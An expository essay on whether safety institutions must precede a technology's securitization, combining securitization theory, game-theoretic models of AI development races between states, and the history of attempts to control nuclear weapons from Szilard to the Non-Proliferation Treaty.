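# Whether safety institutions must be built before a technology becomes a security matter

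## What the claim says and why timing might matter

Governments use safety institutions to control dangerous technologies. These are standing bodies or sets of rules, national or international, with some authority to examine, limit or stop dangerous uses. Examples include aviation regulators and arms treaties with inspectors. A common claim in technology policy is that these institutions must exist before states start to treat a technology as a matter of national security. After that point, according to the claim, secrecy keeps outside examiners out of the laboratories, and rivalry makes every limit look like an advantage for the other side.

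If the claim is right, people who want oversight of a technology have little time to act once armed forces begin to notice it, and those who start late can do little. Artificial intelligence has prompted much of the current interest in the claim, but history offers older cases for testing it: nuclear weapons, outer space, genetic engineering and biological weapons, weapons that states banned before using them widely, and cyber operations. Testing the claim against these cases requires a way to tell when a technology became a security matter and a version of the claim specific enough to be proved wrong.

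### Securitization and its reversal

Scholars of international relations call this change securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies secrecy and exceptional measures. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Its standard statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which the two wrote with Jaap de Wilde.

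Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes securitization as a process that begins when someone with standing, such as a minister, declares that a danger threatens the existence of something with a legitimate claim to survive. That is usually the state, though it can be an economy, a nation or an ecosystem. An audience, which may be the public or only a circle of political and military elites, then has to accept the declaration. Once it does, the speaker can use emergency measures that normal rules would forbid, such as force, special powers or the suspension of ordinary procedure. If the audience does not accept it, the declaration remains only a "securitizing move". The theory leaves open whether the danger is real. Traffic accidents, for example, kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet since 2001 governments have treated only terrorism as a threat that warrants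 suspending civil rights.

Treating a technology as a security matter is likely to harm safety institutions for both political and administrative reasons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a study of American AI policy, describes how choices that had several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions of national survival when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security. This framing removes political support for limits on the technology. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) notes that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme, which also gives them control over the public account of it. Classification removes the evidence a regulator would need to set limits.

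Later scholars doubted that anyone has to make a speech to turn an issue into a security matter. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field by Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, describes a strand of work, sometimes labelled the Paris School, that looks for securitization in the daily routines of police officers, border guards and intelligence staff. In one example, the European Union's shared databases on internal and external security gradually turned some of the officials who used them into security professionals. In another, governments used quite ordinary laws to set up waiting zones inside airports, an exceptional form of confinement. If that view is right, a technology can become a security matter gradually, through routine funding and licensing, with no identifiable date for the change.

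The reverse process, desecuritization, returns an issue to ordinary politics and regulation. The Copenhagen School mostly favours it because its members regard security, in the words of E-International Relations, "as a negative", a sign that normal politics has failed. Critics answer that some dangers, especially climate change, are so grave that only emergency treatment will bring out the resources to meet them. If issues can return to ordinary politics, missing the deadline for building safety institutions need not be final. And if emergency treatment sometimes mobilizes resources for safety, it may be wrong to think in terms of a deadline at all.

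### Dating the change

The Copenhagen definition makes it hard to date when an issue becomes a security matter. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka found that the theory offers very little guidance on how an observer would recognize an audience's acceptance, and there may be several audiences that disagree. In 2003 Tony Blair won Parliament's formal agreement to invade Iraq without the moral support of the British public, so whether and when Iraq became securitized in Britain depends on which audience one counts. Speech is also a poor guide to practice. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and reports that their threat language about AI converges while the administrative practice behind it does not.

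Dated markers avoid most of this trouble. A technology counts here as a security matter once at least one of the following holds:

- a state runs a military programme to develop or use it;
- security agencies, meaning armed forces, intelligence services and the ministries above them, hold authority over it;
- rival states are in an open race for it, each speeding up because it fears that the other will get there first.

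All of these markers leave records, such as a budget or an order, a statute or a decree, or public statements and matching policies on both sides. They may appear at different times. A secret programme may exist for years before outsiders learn of it, so archives may later show that a safety institution its founders thought was early was actually late. The markers also show when a technology became a security matter but not to what extent, because a small defensive research project and a crash effort to build a bomb both count as military programmes.

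A summit declaration, an open letter or a one-off pledge counts as a safety institution only if it leaves behind a body or rules with some authority. A body that can only examine a project has much less authority than one that can stop it, and counting the two alike would make the claim too easy to support.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that safety has to come first can mean different things, and a case that sinks one version may leave another untouched.

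The strongest version of the claim is that early institutions are *necessary*. Unless a safety institution already exists when a technology becomes a security matter, rivals will not be able to build an effective one afterwards. This version is easy to test, because a single effective institution that rivals built from nothing in the middle of a race would refute it.

A more modest version of the claim is that early institutions help. Control is still possible without them, but it comes later, takes more effort or covers less. Testing this requires comparing several cases, and the comparison can mislead because states may agree to early limits mainly on technologies that they do not much want. In that case, their weak interest would explain both the early treaty and the later restraint, and the treaty's timing would have made no difference.

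The remaining version is that institutions built early survive after rivalry begins. It fails wherever states withdraw from early rules, ignore them, or continue the dangerous work somewhere the rules do not cover.

Whether early institutions are necessary, whether they help, and whether they last are separate questions. Early institutions could be necessary but fail to last, which would be the bleakest result because neither early nor late action would work. They could also be very useful without being necessary. An advocate of early action has to show that such institutions are necessary or helpful and that they would last at least somewhat, since an oversight body that collapses at the first serious rivalry achieves very little.

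### The case for early, the case for late, and Collingridge's dilemma

Before a technology becomes a security matter, its researchers publish and travel, so an inspector would be asking to see little that is secret. No ministry, contractor or branch of the armed forces has yet built budgets and careers on it. Nobody knows who will lead, so a rule that binds everyone equally does not look like a concession by anyone in particular. The National University of Singapore's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argues that public concern should be used to build institutions before that concern fades or a crisis forces action.

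One argument for acting late is that states rarely accept binding rules to guard against dangers they have not experienced. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that durable regimes have more often followed a failure than come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl disaster prompted agreement on international nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks. Experts had long understood both risks, but the crises made inaction politically unacceptable. Acting late also has practical advantages, because leaders are by then paying attention and the security agencies now in charge have more money and stronger legal powers than a civilian regulator.

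In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that building institutions in advance is close to hopeless for AI. Governments disagree about how much the technology matters, and each time one of them recognizes its importance, earlier bargains are reopened. He points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and nearly failed once AI became a political issue, because ministers and heads of government took over the negotiations and had little reason to trust compromises that more junior officials had made for other purposes. If he is right about this pattern, it is a stronger reason to doubt that early institutions will last than to doubt that they are useful. Leicht would rather prepare narrow agreements that governments can adopt when their incentives align, as they did in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford a naval race, the United States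 had little need of more ships, and the Washington Naval Treaty became possible.

The argument for lateness partly supports the version of the claim that says building institutions early is helpful. Wilkinson and colleagues, who think foresight alone seldom succeeds, found that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. Their main case studies (a banking crisis, a ransomware attack and a pandemic) are also imperfect comparisons for a weapon. Major governments mostly want the same outcome in a banking crisis, unlike rivals in an arms race.

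In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem that underlies this dispute. Technologies become harder to steer as their effects become known. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that in the early stages "not enough can be known" about harmful consequences to justify control, and that by the time they are apparent "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that Collingridge stressed the sequence of events, whereas later writers have treated uncertainty itself as the central problem.

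Security makes the dilemma worse. Collingridge assumed that knowledge of a technology's effects spreads with the technology. In a classified programme, that knowledge grows inside the programme, so outsiders can lose their chance to control the technology without learning what its effects are.

Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable despite his dilemma: keep several technical options open, make decisions that can be corrected, limit entrenchment, and prefer many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialized and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling point out that these remedies are cited far less often than the dilemma itself. Applied to safety institutions, they make it easier to act early, because a new body can start without the right rules, which nobody can write yet, as long as it has the power to revise the ones it has. Military programmes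 are especially hard cases because large, secret, single-purpose facilities are among the hardest government decisions to correct.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how timing could matter between rivals. Suppose that two states want the same technology and that the whole prize is worth 10. They can agree to share it safely, at 5 each. Or they can race for all of it, with a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out the prize and costs each of them 10. Write p for the chance of disaster and q for a state's chance of winning if there is none. From racing, the state expects

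(1 − p) × 10q − 10p.

At even odds this comes to 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, which is less than the agreed 5, so both states prefer to share. If one state pulls ahead until its odds are 80%, it expects 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 6.2 and prefers to race. If the chance of disaster then turns out to be 30%, the same state expects only 0.7 × 8 − 3 = 2.6 and prefers to share again.

At 10% risk, a state gives up on equal sharing once its odds of winning pass two in three. Above 25% risk, even a state certain of winning would rather share. Equal terms therefore lose their appeal to the leader as states learn who is ahead, which is a reason to act early, but agreement may gain appeal for everyone as states learn how dangerous the technology is, which is a reason to act late. Formal work on AI finds both effects. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that incentives at the moment of signing may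 depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. They compare two simple patterns, racing and pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. They think the results might carry over to the United States and China.

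A good reply to the early half of this argument is that the states need not share equally. At 10% risk and 80–20 odds, the weaker side expects only 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 from racing, and the stronger side expects 6.2. The race is worth 7 to the two of them together, while an agreement is worth 10, and the difference of 3 is the damage they expect racing to do. A split of 7 to 3 leaves both better off than racing. The political scientist James Fearon argued the same way in his bargaining model of war (1995), reasoning that fighting destroys value, so some settlement should exist that both sides prefer to it. If so, the arrival of a clear leader changes the terms of an agreement but does not rule one out.

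Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that a divisible pie is a poor model of such races because the winner may gain a sudden, enormous advantage in power. The objection has some merit, since states can divide the revenue from a technology, but it is hard to see how they would divide military supremacy 7 to 3. The example holds only to the extent that the leader can give the weaker side something it values and can keep.

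Where a split is possible, the obstacles are trust and verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. The table shows what each course is worth in the example. Its last column assumes that a state that races in secret while its rival keeps the bargain is sure to win.

| Chance of disaster | Equal share | Race at even odds | Race at 80% odds | Race at 20% odds | Race in secret against a rival that holds back |
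|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 30% | 5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 4 |

At 10% risk, a state that races in secret gets 8, which is more than either side gets under a 7–3 split. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. At 30% risk with equal shares, a state gets 4 by cheating an honest partner and 5 by keeping the agreement, so it wants to race only if it expects the other to race. This is a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has the same shape. Verification can therefore be far from perfect and still work, because it only has to make each side confident enough that the other will not cheat.

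Even in the harder case, at 10% risk, detection does not have to be certain. If a state caught cheating on the 7–3 split returns to the open race at the old odds, a detection chance of about 70% deters both sides. The weaker state needs closer watching, since cheating would raise it from 3 to 8. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a related test for AI agreements, that the most stable design gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. An agreement that relies only on monitoring may be easy to break suddenly, but once the other side notices, it can drop its own restraint just as fast.

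The weaker state must also trust the leader to keep the agreement in future, because a 7–3 split is worth little if the leader can abandon it after pulling further ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling problem in which a state that may gain a decisive advantage tries to convince its rival that it will not use that advantage against the rival's sovereignty. It could do this by restricting its own options or by accepting losses that an aggressive state would refuse. If the signal fails, the weaker state may attack first.

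The bargaining reply identifies the right obstacle, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about lateness, because verification can itself get harder with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a state that breaks it later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's calibration, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start and 5.74 months if it cheats two years in. With less warning, deterring cheating requires more monitoring, and at month 18.9 the cost of adequate monitoring exceeds what cooperation is worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the first day. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts,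 but the mechanism is general enough to take seriously, at least for technologies whose inputs keep getting cheaper.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

The best-known model of an AI race suggests that information can do harm, whereas everything so far suggests that it helps by letting states see the risk and catch cheats. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its project then succeeds with probability s or ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 −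 e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three levels of knowledge about the teams' capabilities. In an example with two teams, full enmity and a μ of 2, differences in capability can outweigh any advantage from skimping on safety. Their formulas then give a chance of disaster of zero when no team knows any capability, including its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public.

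A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would make a difference, and in this setting it takes full precautions. A team that knows only its own capability has a reason to take risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, where the leader sees a rival just behind and gives up as much safety as it must to stay in front. Public knowledge is generally more dangerous than private knowledge, but the order can reverse when enmity (e) is low and capability (μ) counts for little. With both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% under public knowledge and 78% under private knowledge. Teams are safest throughout when they know nothing about capabilities.

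*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing. It finds that racing dominates when the states are neck and neck, whereas uncertainty about who could win widens the range of conditions in which a pause makes sense. This gives the argument for early action some unexpected support. Before anyone knows who is ahead, equal terms are acceptable and the rivals have no close race to panic about.

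The result about information depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized the model by adding luck, so that the stronger side does not always win. In their version, public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost settles the outcome. In other races openness reduces risk, because states that find themselves far apart compete less. Real people who fall behind may not react this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when participants chose between safe and unsafe development, falling behind drove them toward the unsafe option.

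The sharpest contrast is with Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a large lead before its rival can react. The two results are more compatible than they seem, because the models rest on different assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose their safety level once, cannot respond to each other, and have no agreement for openness to protect, though they concede in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Openness lets rivals who already have an agreement catch each other cheating, but without an agreement it mainly shows them how close the race is. On this reading, the order of events matters in a narrower way than the deadline suggests, in that rivals would do well to have some agreement in place before they find out exactly where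 they stand in the race.

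## Nuclear weapons and the control sought during and after the race for the bomb

Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and it became a security matter within a year. The German army took over the country's uranium research in September 1939, Britain began the first concerted bomb programme soon afterwards, and President Franklin Roosevelt approved a full American effort, later named the Manhattan Project, in late 1941. The open race came later. Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, and by October 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was warning publicly that the other side might answer American atomic bombs with its own. Almost every attempt to control the bomb came late relative to these dates, except for the work of one physicist who was unemployed at the time.

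### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about atomic explosives since 1933, when he realized that a neutron striking the right kind of atom might release two more neutrons, which would strike further atoms and start a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought the mechanism unworkable (which it was, for the elements Szilard then had in mind) and suspected him of wanting money. Szilard had expected this reaction. He wrote that to many people it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late" to take any, which is the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years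 later.

Fission made the danger concrete, provided that each split atom released more than one neutron. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, warning that a request for secrecy might follow. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a request, and Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

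Szilard and his friends then began a serious effort to delay publication. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay his own papers, two prominent British physicists promised support, and the editor of the main American physics journal joined in. Under their scheme, authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold off printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The scheme was sensible because it addressed scientists' main professional risk in not publishing, which was losing credit for a discovery.

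Joliot refused. According to Weart, he disliked secrecy on principle, needed publications to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, because he knew of it only through two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. His team also thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only design anyone had considered, one that needed tons of natural uranium. The physicist Henry Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), suggests a pettier reason, that an American letter on the subject had appeared in print after being sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

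Publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, and self-censorship soon became fairly complete. Among other things, physicists withheld the finding that pure graphite can slow neutrons enough for a reactor to run. German physicists gave up on graphite because of a faulty measurement.

The first limit that worked in this field came late, after the war had begun. Szilard's plan to withhold results failed in early 1939 because the danger looked remote and scientists had much to lose by staying silent, not because any ministry blocked it. The war changed both conditions. The later success is only weak evidence that rivals can agree on limits, since keeping results from an enemy is far easier than reaching an agreement with one.

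### Bohr and the Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control before the weapon existed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note that his July memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but gave no detail on inspection, raw materials or the order of steps. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression, but he had mainly raised concern that he might be a security risk. In September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched.

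The secrecy protected less than they supposed, because Soviet spies were already reporting from inside the project. Telling Stalin would have given away little that he could not learn anyway, and might or might not have built some trust. Still, the episode shows how a classified programme treats outside advice, since the person best placed to warn about a race came under suspicion for proposing to talk to the other side.

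In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, made the last attempt at control before the bomb was used. The Franck Report argued that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would make a later agreement much harder to reach. It proposed a demonstration on a desert or barren island before observers from many nations. It also warned that even a demonstration would be unwise if the government thought international control unlikely, since the race would begin as soon as the weapon became known. Within days a panel of four senior project scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. By then the programme had cost about two billion dollars and the war was still going on. The people who wanted to consider the bomb's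 long-term effects had no government office from which to do so.

### An authority that would own the mines

International control of atomic energy became official policy within months of Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which could study the issue and make proposals but not give orders. To prepare the American position, the State Department turned to a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee's consultants, of whom Oppenheimer was the most prominent, finished their plan in March 1946.

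*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from the weakness of inspection. If states may run reactors for power but may not use the plutonium in bombs, an inspector has to judge what a reactor's owner intends, because the reactor looks the same whether or not its plutonium is meant for bombs. Each state also has to worry about what its rival's inspected reactors are for. The consultants concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security under such a rule.

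The proposed Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would have changed what counted as a violation. It would own all uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant able to make bomb material. States could still do research and run power stations with fuel the authority supplied. Anyone else who opened a mine or built a plutonium reactor would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose they gave. Inspectors would therefore only have to find the mine or reactor, not prove intent.

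The authority would also do its own research, including research on explosives, because an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognize a new route to the bomb and would not attract good scientists. It would spread its plants across many countries so that, if the system collapsed and states seized the plants on their soil, no state would start with a monopoly and the seizures would serve as a public warning. Bernard Baruch later estimated that a seizure would give about a year's warning, or less if the state had prepared in secret.

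The plan relied on "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no such fuel is possible. National power stations would therefore have held material usable in bombs, and inspectors would again have had to judge countries' intentions.

The transition to international control was the harder problem. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* devoted a chapter to it, reassuring American readers that the plants would stay in the United States throughout, so that if the plan broke down the country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". It conceded that sharing theoretical knowledge might shorten a rival's effort by a year or so. But the plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans kept their bombs, and to trust them to complete the transition.

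President Truman appointed Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan, and Baruch rewrote it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and an end to the great powers' veto in atomic matters. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, offered a plan that began with American disarmament.

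| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | The authority controls supplies, with more room for private firms | States keep them |
| Plants able to make bomb material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority manages them and owns the product | States keep them |
| Existing American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages | The United States gives them up once control works | The United States destroys them within three months |
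| Punishment | Other states respond to the alarm | The treaty fixes penalties, with no veto | Each state applies its own laws, and the veto stays |

Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's insistence on an early survey of Soviet uranium as a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what it wanted and then walk away. The criticism is fair, but Baruch shares the blame with the consultants, who had also made control of raw materials the first job. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their progress, and that the plan required them to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

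The public quarrel was about the veto, which mattered much less. If a great power seized a plant and began building bombs, the voting rules would not determine whether the others responded, as Acheson and Wallace both thought. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, and he found it hard to back down.

The Soviet position shifted a little. Stalin's papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. At the end of December the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This effectively ended the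 plan, because the proposals next went to the Security Council, where Moscow could block them.

### Whether any deal was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Better preparation and clearer diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet programme, which Soviet leaders would have seen as a mortal risk. American support was also weak. The armed forces wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe, and many officials expected the American lead to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the United States was the leader, thought its odds were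 very good, and saw little reason to share.

A simpler explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. The crash programme of August 1945 and Stalin's dislike of foreign inspectors support this claim. If he was right, the details of Baruch's plan hardly mattered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports a different view, that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Different terms might have met that objection.

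The evidence from 1946 strongly suggests that both governments were unwilling to agree. By the middle of that year neither was still negotiating in good faith, and each was chiefly trying to make the other look responsible for the failure. This is weaker evidence about 1944. Stalin committed fully to the bomb only after Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe list rough parity in military power among the few changes that might have made a bargain possible. Before July 1945 nobody had a bomb, although one side was far closer. Bohr's proposal was therefore better timed than Baruch's, but it still required two wartime leaders to confide in Stalin and Stalin to admit inspectors, which it is hard to believe he would have done. The other changes on Zaidi and Dafoe's list are even more drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a successful American attack on the Soviet programme.

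### What the rivals built during the race

The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952. By the end of the decade there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, up from fewer than 20 in 1947. But during those years the rivals also began to agree on smaller measures.

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, following President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, from which it grew. Its missions were to help countries use nuclear power and to check that they did not divert nuclear material to weapons. The forum essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* correctly calls it "much weaker" than the authority proposed in 1946, since the agency owns no mines and runs no power plants. Its two missions also conflict, because help with nuclear power can help a country build weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor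 that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Negotiators had wanted to end all tests, but underground explosions can resemble earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets offered two or three. They settled on banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in those environments again.

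The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows that rivals can build something effective after a race has begun. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public since the 1950s. But it did little to slow the race. The two superpowers gave up a form of testing they could do without, and they exploded more devices underground after 1963 than they had exploded anywhere before then.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, went further, though mainly by limiting other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together. It recognizes only five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

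Each of the other members must also accept IAEA safeguards. The state declares all its nuclear material, plant operators keep accounts, and inspectors measure the stocks and check them against the books. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. They aim to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month. If the figures do not add up, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

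This arrangement left plants in national hands and relied on good faith and inspectors to prevent their use for bombs, which the consultants of 1946 had judged unworkable. They were partly right. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, some of it at a site that inspectors visited regularly. Inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's plutonium accounts were false, and the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. After the Iraqi case, the agency obtained wider rights to look for undeclared sites in states that consented. But of the more than 180 countries that have joined the treaty as non-nuclear states, only North Korea has acquired the bomb. Inspection worked much better than its critics expected, partly because most of the inspected states were not racing to build a bomb.

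### Kennedy's forecast and the nine

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a US president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

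Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline for judging the treaty, though the gap between forecast and outcome is often credited to it. He was describing what might happen if nobody acted, at a time when he wanted support for a test ban, and many of the states able to build a bomb had no firm plan to do so. Apart from North Korea, every country that has built a bomb since 1968 did so outside the treaty. This could mean that the treaty restrains its members, or that the states most determined to have the bomb refused to join.

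Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the two explanations in a 2016 statistical study. They found that treaty members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the kinds of states that choose to join. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber had reported in 2014 that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were also less likely to seek a bomb. Neither result shows how many of the nuclear states Kennedy warned about failed to appear for each reason.

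West Germany promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, 14 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and relied on American protection. Sweden, which had no such alliance, studied a bomb through the 1950s and gave up the option in the 1960s, largely because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, when American troop withdrawals made its alliance with the United States look doubtful. It ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure but kept trying to buy a plant for extracting plutonium, and stopped only after the United States threatened the whole relationship.

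For allies with both the means and a motive, American protection and threats probably did more than the treaty. The treaty made those threats easier to carry out, because it gave suppliers a shared standard for refusing technology and inspectors a way to catch cheating early. It also reassured countries that did not much want a bomb but feared that a neighbour might. At a guess, the treaty accounts for a substantial minority of the gap. All these causes took effect after the technology had become a security matter, and the alliances existed only because of the rivalry.

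### Safety inside the weapons programmes

Military programmes also built their own safety measures. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American weapons stationed with allies in Europe.

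The locks stop a soldier or an ally from using a weapon without a code from higher command. Safety in a crash or a fire, the concern at Goldsboro, depends instead on the bomb's design, which engineers kept improving for decades. The Air Force resisted locks on its own bombers and missiles for years because a lost code could delay a launch. It also kept armed bombers constantly in the air until 1968, when a bomber crash scattered plutonium on foreign soil for the second time in two years. Commanders accepted safety measures that strengthened central control much more readily than those that reduced readiness.

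In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan examined how well the system learned from its mistakes. He used newly declassified records and found near-misses that even senior officials had not known about. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear. The resulting sabotage alarm was wrongly wired at an airfield in Wisconsin and sent pilots there running to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile launch from Cuba because someone had loaded a training tape.

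No bomb went off, though Sagan thought that luck, and not only the safeguards, played a large part in this. His finding about learning from errors is more important here. Units had reasons to hide errors that would damage careers or embarrass their command, and classification made hiding them easy. A commander could install a lock without outside help, but keeping an honest record of failures required someone outside the chain of command who had a right to see it.

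The civilian side of the American programme shows what an outside body can do and how long it can take to create one. In 1946, after a fight over how much power the armed forces should have, Congress gave the atomic programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. This only partly desecuritized the programme, because the commission's main business was making bombs. In 1954 Congress also told it to promote private nuclear power and regulate its safety. The commission was thus a safety institution in place before the first commercial reactor, but it had a strong interest in not finding problems. At hearings in 1972, some of its own experts testified to doubts, which their superiors had played down, about emergency cooling systems.

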